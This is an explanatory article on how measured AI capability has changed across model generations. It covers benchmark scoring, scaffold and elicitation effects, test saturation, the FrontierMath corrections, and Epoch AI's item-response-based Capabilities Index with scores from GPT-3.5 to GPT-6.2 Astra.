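# How measured AI capability has changed from one model generation to the next

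## What is being measured, and what counts as a model generation?

AI developers release new models every few months and publish test results with each one. The tests cover science questions, programming, office work and much else. Outside groups repeat some of these tests and add their own. Researchers, investors and governments then line up the results by date to judge how fast AI is improving. Their answer depends on how the testers ran each test and which models they compare.

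An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it handles a large body of examples well. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. A frontier model is one at or near the best measured capability when it is released, so the frontier models of 2023 are well behind the frontier now.

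### From a question to a score

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a ready-made version of the test in a library from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a question about two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model must pick an energy difference at which a physicist could clearly tell the states apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹ electronvolts. The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the state's lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, that uncertainty is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so the answer is 10⁻⁴, the only option larger than that.

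The tester's software places the question inside a prompt, which is the full text the model receives, along with an instruction to reply with the word ANSWER, a colon and one letter. A short program searches the reply for that pattern, compares the letter with the answer key and records a one for a match or a zero otherwise. The software then averages these marks to get the model's score. In a run from December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%, compared with 69.7% for human experts. One question is worth about half a percentage point. The standard error, a measure of how far chance moves a score, was between 2 and 3.5 points, so a lead of two or three points after a single run is weak evidence that one model is better.

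This procedure checks only whether the model put the right letter in the right place, not whether it got the physics right. A model that works out the correct energy and then writes "the first one" gets no credit. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, found that several models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. One of them, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% over 16 runs because it often didn't follow the required format.

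A model's capability therefore differs from its score. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A score records how often one model succeeded on one set of tasks under one set of conditions, and it may understate capability if those conditions limited the model's performance. A score can also overstate capability, for instance through contamination, which occurs when the model's training data contains test questions or answers.

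### Why one model has several scores

When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same model on the benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but could not say which ones, since developers often don't report the prompt they used.

A gap that large seems unusual for a simple exam. Epoch AI ran GPQA independently on models from 2023 to 2025, and most of its scores were close to the developers' own. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* also reports what happened when several prompts and settings were tried on one of OpenAI's open models. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeat runs with nothing changed varied about as much.

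Another setting is how long a model works on each question. A reasoning model is trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, identifies o1, from December 2024, as OpenAI's first. Many reasoning models let the user choose a level of effort, and testers who choose different levels get different scores from the same model.

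Agents leave much more room for disagreement. An agent is a model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and is allowed to take many steps towards a goal. The software that supplies the tools and manages the steps is called the scaffold. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifts scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

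*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested this on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and reading files. Starace ran five models under three scaffolds. One was a plain loop of reasoning and acting, one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one made the model write a complete plan before it acted. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 6 points. The plain loop also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from planning and how much from better tools. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but at the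 harder level the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the elaborate ones.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, including work on prompts and tools and the computing budget. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit evaluator, does this. METR's staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the real test on separate tasks, with six attempts at each and a limit on time and text. Elicitation can change scores greatly. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. Starace also notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others,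 and that it regards its published numbers as reasonable lower bounds.

Some of the variation in scores comes from the software and hardware used to run the test. Epoch AI found that several companies that host open models cut replies short. On one host, a model scored the same at all three effort levels because the effort setting never reached it. Anthropic's engineers point out that a momentary spike in memory use can end an agent's run that would otherwise have succeeded, so the hardware allowance also affects the score.

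Testers usually give all models the same scaffold when they want to compare them. To find out the most that AI can do, they instead give each model the best product available and accept a less clean comparison. Readers need to know these choices to interpret a published score. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra ran at its "xhigh" reasoning setting on all 122 tasks. Fable ran at its maximum setting, and its score covered 113 tasks because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model took over. It is unclear whether those nine tasks would have widened or narrowed the lead.

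### What counts as a generation

A model generation is a major numbered step in one developer's line of models, such as OpenAI's step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The developer picks the number, and no outside standard sets how much a model must improve to get a new one. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra came out roughly 13 months after GPT-5. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, Astra came out a little under two months after the GPT-5.6 models.

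9to5Mac lists six numbered releases between GPT-5 and GPT-6, from 5.1 to 5.6, some of them in several variants. A chart of only the whole-numbered models would show one jump where customers got seven smaller ones. Large improvements can also come without a new GPT number. By Lee's figures, o1 could complete programming tasks about ten times as long as GPT-4 could, but OpenAI named it outside the GPT sequence.

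One name can also cover several models. GPT-5 launched as a family of GPT-5, Mini, Nano and Pro, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes a router that switches between reasoning and non-reasoning models depending on the question. Two people using "GPT-5" on the same day may therefore have received answers from different models. A score for "GPT-5" is ambiguous unless the tester reports which model ran and at what reasoning effort.

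These problems affect even simple before-and-after comparisons. Epoch AI tried to compare the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Most tests on which GPT-3 had earned a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 was released, meaning that leading models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Epoch could not find results for the original GPT-4 on three newer tests, so it used results from the June 2023 and April 2024 versions. These versions probably already included some of the improvement, so Epoch treats the measured gains as a loose lower bound.

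Measurements may miss the most capable models, because developers use new models internally before releasing them and outsiders normally cannot test unreleased models. Between August and October 2026, METR had unusual access inside Anthropic, including to results from unreleased models. Anthropic had published an estimate that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. Using Anthropic's own index, METR estimated 1.9 times, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures do not conflict. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to including the unreleased models.

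### Three ways to compare models over time

People who ask how much AI improved in a year may have any of three comparisons in mind.

The best score so far is the highest score any model has reached by a given date. It can never fall, because a weaker new model doesn't change the record. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* bases its trend on a series of these scores. This measure is useful for tracking what AI can do at all, but it leaves out every developer except the current leader, and the record may belong to a model that few people can afford to use.

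Comparing successive models in one product line tracks a single developer, and scores can fall from one model to the next. The test conditions often change along with the model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces such changes in Anthropic's reports on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems with three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 trials, then averaged five trials at maximum effort for Opus 4.7. These changes may explain some of the differences between the scores. OpenAI likewise updated the scaffold of its Codex agent alongside GPT-6 Astra, so the 1.9-fold speed gain it reported on one computer-use test reflects both changes.

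The remaining comparison is of what the same amount of money buys at two dates. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, outscored the older GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. For someone who could previously afford only a cheap model, that is a large improvement, even if the best available score had barely changed.

The figures below are invented. They describe one year in which Alder and Birch are the only two developers in the market and every model is tested on the same benchmark under the same conditions.

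| Model | Released | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 3 | January | 60% | $1.00 |
| Alder 3 Mini | January | 30% | $0.10 |
| Birch 1 | January | 70% | $4.00 |
| Birch 2 | June | 68% | $1.00 |
| Alder 4 | November | 72% | $4.00 |
| Alder 4 Mini | November | 66% | $0.10 |

The best score so far rose 2 points, from 70% to 72%. Alder's main line rose 12 points, from 60% to 72%, though the new model costs four times as much to run. Birch's line fell 2 points while its price dropped by three quarters. The best score a customer could get for ten cents a task rose 36 points, from 30% to 66%, but for a dollar a task it rose only 8, so the gain at a fixed price depends on which price is chosen. Someone could truthfully describe this year as a stall, as steady progress or as a leap. The sizes of the gains are also not strictly comparable. Epoch AI argues that a rise from 90% to 95%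 is probably harder and more significant than one from 50% to 55%.

### The kinds of measurement

Exam-style benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, and task sets such as SWE-bench Verified, measure the share of fixed items that a model gets right. Combined indices merge many such results into one score per model. Epoch AI (2026) introduced one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because single tests were saturating. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four benchmark scores for each model. Other tests measure a task's difficulty by how many hours a skilled person needs to complete it. METR uses such tasks to calculate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. Records of real work come from companies that track how their own staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data from OpenAI and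 Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in practice than the benchmarks imply.

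## How far have test scores risen, and why do tests stop being informative?

Researchers were replacing language-model tests well before 2025, usually because models had caught up with the old ones. GLUE, from 2018, tested understanding of English sentences with tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, appeared in 2019, and models passed human performance on it within eighteen months (Esposito and Zhang, 2026, *The Benchmark Ceiling*). MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, and MATH, a set of competition problems, came next. By late 2024 MATH could barely separate the leading models, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

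MMLU-Pro, a harder replacement for MMLU released in 2024, has over 12,000 questions with ten answer options each. At first, it separated models more clearly than MMLU did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one percentage point apart on MMLU but nine apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, though, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro all scored above 87% and were within about four points of each other.

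### Scores since 2025

The table below gives an early and a recent score for five well-known tests. Two of the early scores come from *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), and a third comes from *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, The Decoder's account of the December 2025 launch. Most of the recent scores come from the table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, but the one for SWE-bench Verified comes from *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025).

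| Test | Early score | Recent score | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | about 75%, December 2024 | 96.0%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Bengio and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5%, early 2025 | 65.0%, Claude Fable 5.1 with tools, September 2026 | Bengio and colleagues; OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | henry; OpenAI |
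| ARC-AGI-2 | 17.6%, GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 95.0%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The Decoder; OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.8%, Gemini 2.5, March 2025 | 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Stanford HAI; Buntz |

Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath Tier 4 were new when models got the early scores shown here. The other three tests were already in use, so their scores have probably risen more since launch than these figures show.

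Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI's o3 was the first model to beat the expert baseline of 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science exam described earlier. It scored 87.7% in late 2024. The table shows 75% for the same period, probably because OpenAI had announced o3 but not yet released it. The expert baseline is also uncertain, since Inspect Evals lists it as 69.7%.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of about 2,700 very difficult questions from dozens of academic fields. Some are multiple-choice, others need a short answer, and some include an image. The best score was about 25% in October 2025 and 41.0% in December, when Buntz compared the leading models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools. Buntz's table does not show whether the December models had tools, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 41.0% came from the models themselves. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, behind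 three Claude models.

In the ARC-AGI puzzles, a model sees a few solved examples of a grid pattern, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. On ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 17.6%, and GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% about a month later. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small game-like environments, where the model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments.

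OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but that score depended on the software around the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that a custom setup let Astra keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which removes that reasoning after every move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers cannot use the custom setup. The lower score therefore seems better for comparing developers, while the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do. The lower score is still about twice the 30.2% that OpenAI lists for Claude Opus 5.

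In SWE-bench, a model receives a codebase and a description of a real fault, and must write a patch that fixes it. Stanford HAI's figure of "close to 100%" for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 is a percentage of a human baseline, not the share of faults fixed. The best entry on the shared leaderboard in February 2026 fixed 76.8% of the faults, and the 80.9% in the table is Anthropic's own result.

OpenAI's September 2026 table replaces SWE-bench with newer programming tests, and there were good reasons for the change. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often fail have faulty checks, which reject working patches. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified and, in the same month, 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor covering four programming languages.

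### FrontierMath and its corrections

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 because models were scoring close to the maximum on older mathematics tests. More than 60 mathematicians wrote unpublished problems in three tiers, from olympiad level to early doctoral research. Leading models initially solved under 2% of them. Fields medalist Terence Tao thought the hardest tier might remain beyond AI's ability for several years. By early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 50% of the problems across the three tiers, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

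Epoch had meanwhile added a fourth tier of 50 problems in July 2025. Most of the authors were professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent weeks on a piece of research and then reduced it to a question whose answer a program could check. At launch, models had solved three of the problems across all test runs, and they had relied on correct assumptions without justifying them. Epoch warned on its website that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

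The FrontierMath Tier 4 problems remained hard for AI models for 14 months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13%. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%.

Epoch had corrected the test in between. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After mathematicians checked the flags, the count rose to 42% of problems across all tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch fixed 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If correct solutions to all 19 faulty problems would have been marked wrong, no model could have scored much above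 60% on the old version of Tier 4.

The 5% and 97.6% scores therefore come from different versions of the test, and corrections to the test probably explain some of the jump from 38% to 83%. The corrections cannot explain most of the rise since launch, because solving three out of 31 sound problems would still give a score of only about 10%.

Two of the 43 problems are public and Epoch excludes them from its scores, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the remaining 41. GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before. The mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was close to his own.

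OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which could inflate its models' scores. However, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch had withheld, the opposite of what we would expect if access had inflated its score.

### How a test loses its power to separate models

A question helps compare two models only if one is likely to get it right and the other wrong. Esposito and Zhang build a simple mathematical model on this idea, in which a question separates models best when its difficulty matches the ability of the current leaders. The leaders all get much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. As models improve, the easy questions stop separating them first, and the ranking depends on a shrinking number of hard ones, which are also the most expensive to replace because few people can write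 them.

GPQA Diamond has nearly reached that point. OpenAI's table lists scores for six models, from 92.6% to 96.0%. The 3.4-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is about seven of the test's 198 questions. If the models' mistakes are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so chance alone could plausibly produce the whole gap.

Errors in the answer key also matter more as scores rise. GPT-6 Astra missed about eight questions on GPQA Diamond. If the key had five wrong answers, they would hardly affect a comparison of two models that score around 50%, but they could account for most of Astra's misses. Near the top, a model could even raise its score by giving the same wrong answer as the key.

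In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its grading program for one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem. When it regraded the old answers, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). One problem was worth about two percentage points, and the record score at the time was around 30%.

Some published error rates for benchmarks need careful reading. Stanford HAI cites rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% across nine benchmarks, with the highest on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The chart's label, "Precision@50", suggests that 42% of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, rather than 42% of the whole test.

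### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common saturation is. They collected 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly from developers' reports and widely cited papers, and gave each a saturation index between 0 and 1. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. It is close to 1 when noise could explain the gap, and close to 0 when the gap is too large for noise to explain.

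By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. This count is less certain than it seems, because it depends on how the number of questions enters the standard error. The study uses the square root of that number instead of the number itself, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating.

The top five GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's table show how much using the square root of the question count matters. They range from 93.7% to 96.0%, a gap of 2.3 points. With the square root, the 198 questions count as about 14, so the standard error is 8.3 points and the index is very high, at 0.93. With all 198 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points and the index is only moderate, at 0.34. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change across their whole sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of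 the benchmarks changed much less, so the study is better evidence of which tests are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

The index also measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other. Five models that all score 20% would look as saturated as five that all score 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call the first situation stagnation, and note that a new kind of model can end it. Their count of 29 is therefore not a count of the tests that AI has mastered.

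The study then looked for properties that keep a benchmark informative. Many test developers keep their questions secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training, but secrecy made no detectable difference. A plausible explanation is that secrecy prevents memorisation, but model developers can still train for the style and subject of a well-known test, and a model that really gets better at the subject will score higher anyway. The evidence is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets.

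In an analysis of all the properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Developers have had more time to improve on older tests. The raw trend with age is weak, though, as about 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against about 55% of those more than five years old, and chance could explain that difference. Longer tests are less prone to saturation because they have less random error and can reveal smaller differences between models. Part of this result is built into the index, which falls automatically when a test has more questions and the scores stay the same.

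### What solved questions can still reveal

Two models can solve the same problem, one directly and the other after false starts. They get the same score, but the transcript, the full record of what each model wrote and did, may show the difference. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested whether this information is usable.

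The researchers simulated saturation with past results on questions from science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. For each of two half-years, they took eight newly released models and used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. A question counted as saturated if the three best reference models had all answered it correctly. The researchers then tried several methods of predicting the new models' ability from their correct answers to saturated questions alone. To check the predictions, they measured each model's ability on the harder questions with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability and difficulty together.

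The best method had another AI model compare transcripts in pairs and judge which showed more capability. Its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the reference models. The researchers describe this as a 5.3-fold reduction, but the typical error, which is the square root, fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5, a little over twofold. The baseline was also easy to beat because it assumed that new models are no better than the reference models. A simple forecast of steady improvement might have beaten it too.

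Pairwise judging had the lowest error in all four subjects, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in programming and cybersecurity. Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning. When the researchers removed it, the error in programming rose from 0.18 to 0.62. This is a practical problem because developers of closed models often hide the reasoning. Even without the reasoning, pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six closed models the researchers tried, though only in programming.

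The method performed worst on models from the first half of 2025, when reasoning models first appeared among those it had to predict. In mathematics, it underestimated their measured ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, with a mean squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for non-reasoning models released in the same period. Evaluators who relied on transcripts then would have missed one of the largest advances of recent years. The method seems promising as a supplement to new tests, but not yet as a replacement.

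### Tests chosen because models fail them

New tests are therefore still needed, and researchers look for ones that current models fail, because only those can distinguish the leading models. But low initial scores on these tests partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the latest extension of FrontierMath, a set of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all unsolved as of August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in the same period, and neither score measures the share of mathematics it can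 do.

Selecting questions that a model gets wrong can also make the first gains on a new test look too large. Suppose a model has an even chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 candidate questions, and the designers keep only the roughly 500 it gets wrong. Its score at launch is 0%. If the same model takes the test again, it will score about 50% without having improved. Real models answer more consistently, so the effect is smaller in practice. It is unclear how much it added to any of the rises described above, but it cannot explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

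Comparing model generations also becomes harder when developers stop reporting older tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, opens with results on Agents' Last Exam, FrontierCode 2.0 and other recent tests of professional work, programming and science. These models share few reported tests with those of 2024. Researchers also build tests mostly for tasks that are easy to mark. Stanford HAI points out that benchmarks for robotics, groups of AI agents and people working with AI remain underdeveloped because such tasks are hard to standardise. Slow progress in those areas could easily go unrecorded.

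Fixed tests still have a clear advantage over announcements of individual feats, because their scores count failures as well as successes. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Tao's complaint that developers publicise only their successes, which leaves outsiders unable to work out a success rate.

Some recent tests target a particular suspected weakness rather than general difficulty. On ClockBench, the best model in March 2026 correctly read 50.6% of the analogue clocks pictured, compared with about 90% for people. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to test whether they learn from their mistakes. Epoch found little evidence that they do. Those results predate GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 two months later. However, ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a model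 works out a new game, while EBR-bench measures whether it gets better at the same game with practice, so Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 does not show how it would do on EBR-bench.

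## How can scores on different tests be put on one scale?

No single test can usefully compare the models of early 2023 with those of late 2026. The newest models score near the maximum on tests that were informative for the older ones, and the older models would score close to zero on tests that are still hard for the newest. The scores below, from Epoch AI, show this for three mathematics tests. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice problems for an American high-school competition. The FrontierMath column covers that test's first three tiers. A dash means the data contain no score.

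| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | – | 6% | 0% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | January 2025 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but scores from other models link the tests they were given. GPT-4 was tested on both GSM8K and the competition problems, and o3-mini on both the competition problems and FrontierMath. With enough such overlaps, a statistician can work out how much harder one test is than another, and then place all the models on one scale.

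### Ability and difficulty

The usual method is item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a common version to mathematics questions:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured in the same units. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

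Suppose that a question has discrimination a = 1 and difficulty 2. A model of ability 1 succeeds 27% of the time and a model of ability 3 succeeds 73% of the time, so a few dozen such questions would separate the two models reliably. On a question of difficulty −3, the same models succeed 98.2% and 99.8% of the time, so it would take hundreds of such questions to show which model is better. Higher discrimination helps only when the models' abilities are near the question's difficulty. If a = 3, the two success rates on the question of difficulty 2 become about 5% and 95%.

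The same formula can link two tests through a model that takes both. Suppose there is an easy test and a hard one, each made up of equally difficult questions with a = 1. Model A takes only the easy test and Model B takes only the hard one. Each scores 50%, so each model's ability equals the difficulty of the test it took. Model C takes both and scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. By the formula, C's ability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder, and B is 4 units more able than A, although A and B never answered the same question.

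This works well only if the linking models score somewhere in the middle. A rise from 50% to 51% on the easy test would move C's estimated ability by 0.04 units, but a rise from 98% to 99% would move it by 0.7. Close to the ceiling, one lucky answer or one error in the answer key can shift the whole link. Epoch AI's data have this problem. Only five models took both GSM8K and the competition problems, and all five scored at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second. Those two tests alone would give a very poor link between 2023 models and 2025 models, so an index has to use many other tests as well.

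### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses almost the same formula, but applies it to a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of its answer to one question. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's overall difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a short stretch of the scale, and the more their difficulty varies, the more gradual the rise. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a varied test can measure a wide range of capability but has few questions at each level, which makes its results noisier.

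Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. The software resolves this circularity by searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI keeps old, saturated ones such as MMLU and GSM8K because they are the only ones on which the earliest models earned informative scores.

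The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. The formula would predict the same scores if Epoch AI added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if it doubled them all and halved every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. The scale has no maximum.

Scores can change after publication because each update refits every model and benchmark together, so a new model's lead of a point or two is provisional. In Epoch AI's fit to data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026, Epoch AI had GPT-5.2 slightly ahead, at 153.3 to 153.1.

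One model can also have several scores on the index, as it can on the underlying tests. In the data behind the mathematics table above, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an ECI of 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. That 4.4-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart.

The index ranks Google DeepMind's models, and Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind it. Members of the company's safety team also helped write the paper. Epoch AI describes the index as an independent product to which it has full rights. Epoch AI also publishes the code, so outsiders can check whether the method favours anyone.

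### Scores from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The table lists leading models from each period, with a 90% interval showing the uncertainty of each score. Most of the figures come from the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
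| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
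| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 174 | – |

Two rows come from other fits. The standard index leaves out models released before 2023, so the GPT-3.5 score is from a fit that Epoch AI extended back to 2021. GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the September data, so its score of 174 is from a later fit. Its lead of more than 11 points over Claude Fable 5 is therefore approximate, but it is much larger than the shifts between fits described above.

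The GPT-3.5 interval is 18 points wide because few benchmarks from that time are still in use and the model has few scores. This makes the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 very uncertain. The intervals also depend on the two fixed models, which have no uncertainty by definition. For example, GPT-5.1 scored close to GPT-5 and has an interval about two points wide, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored nearly 12 points higher and has an interval about six points wide.

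GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release, longer than any model since. Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the leader had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took first place in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

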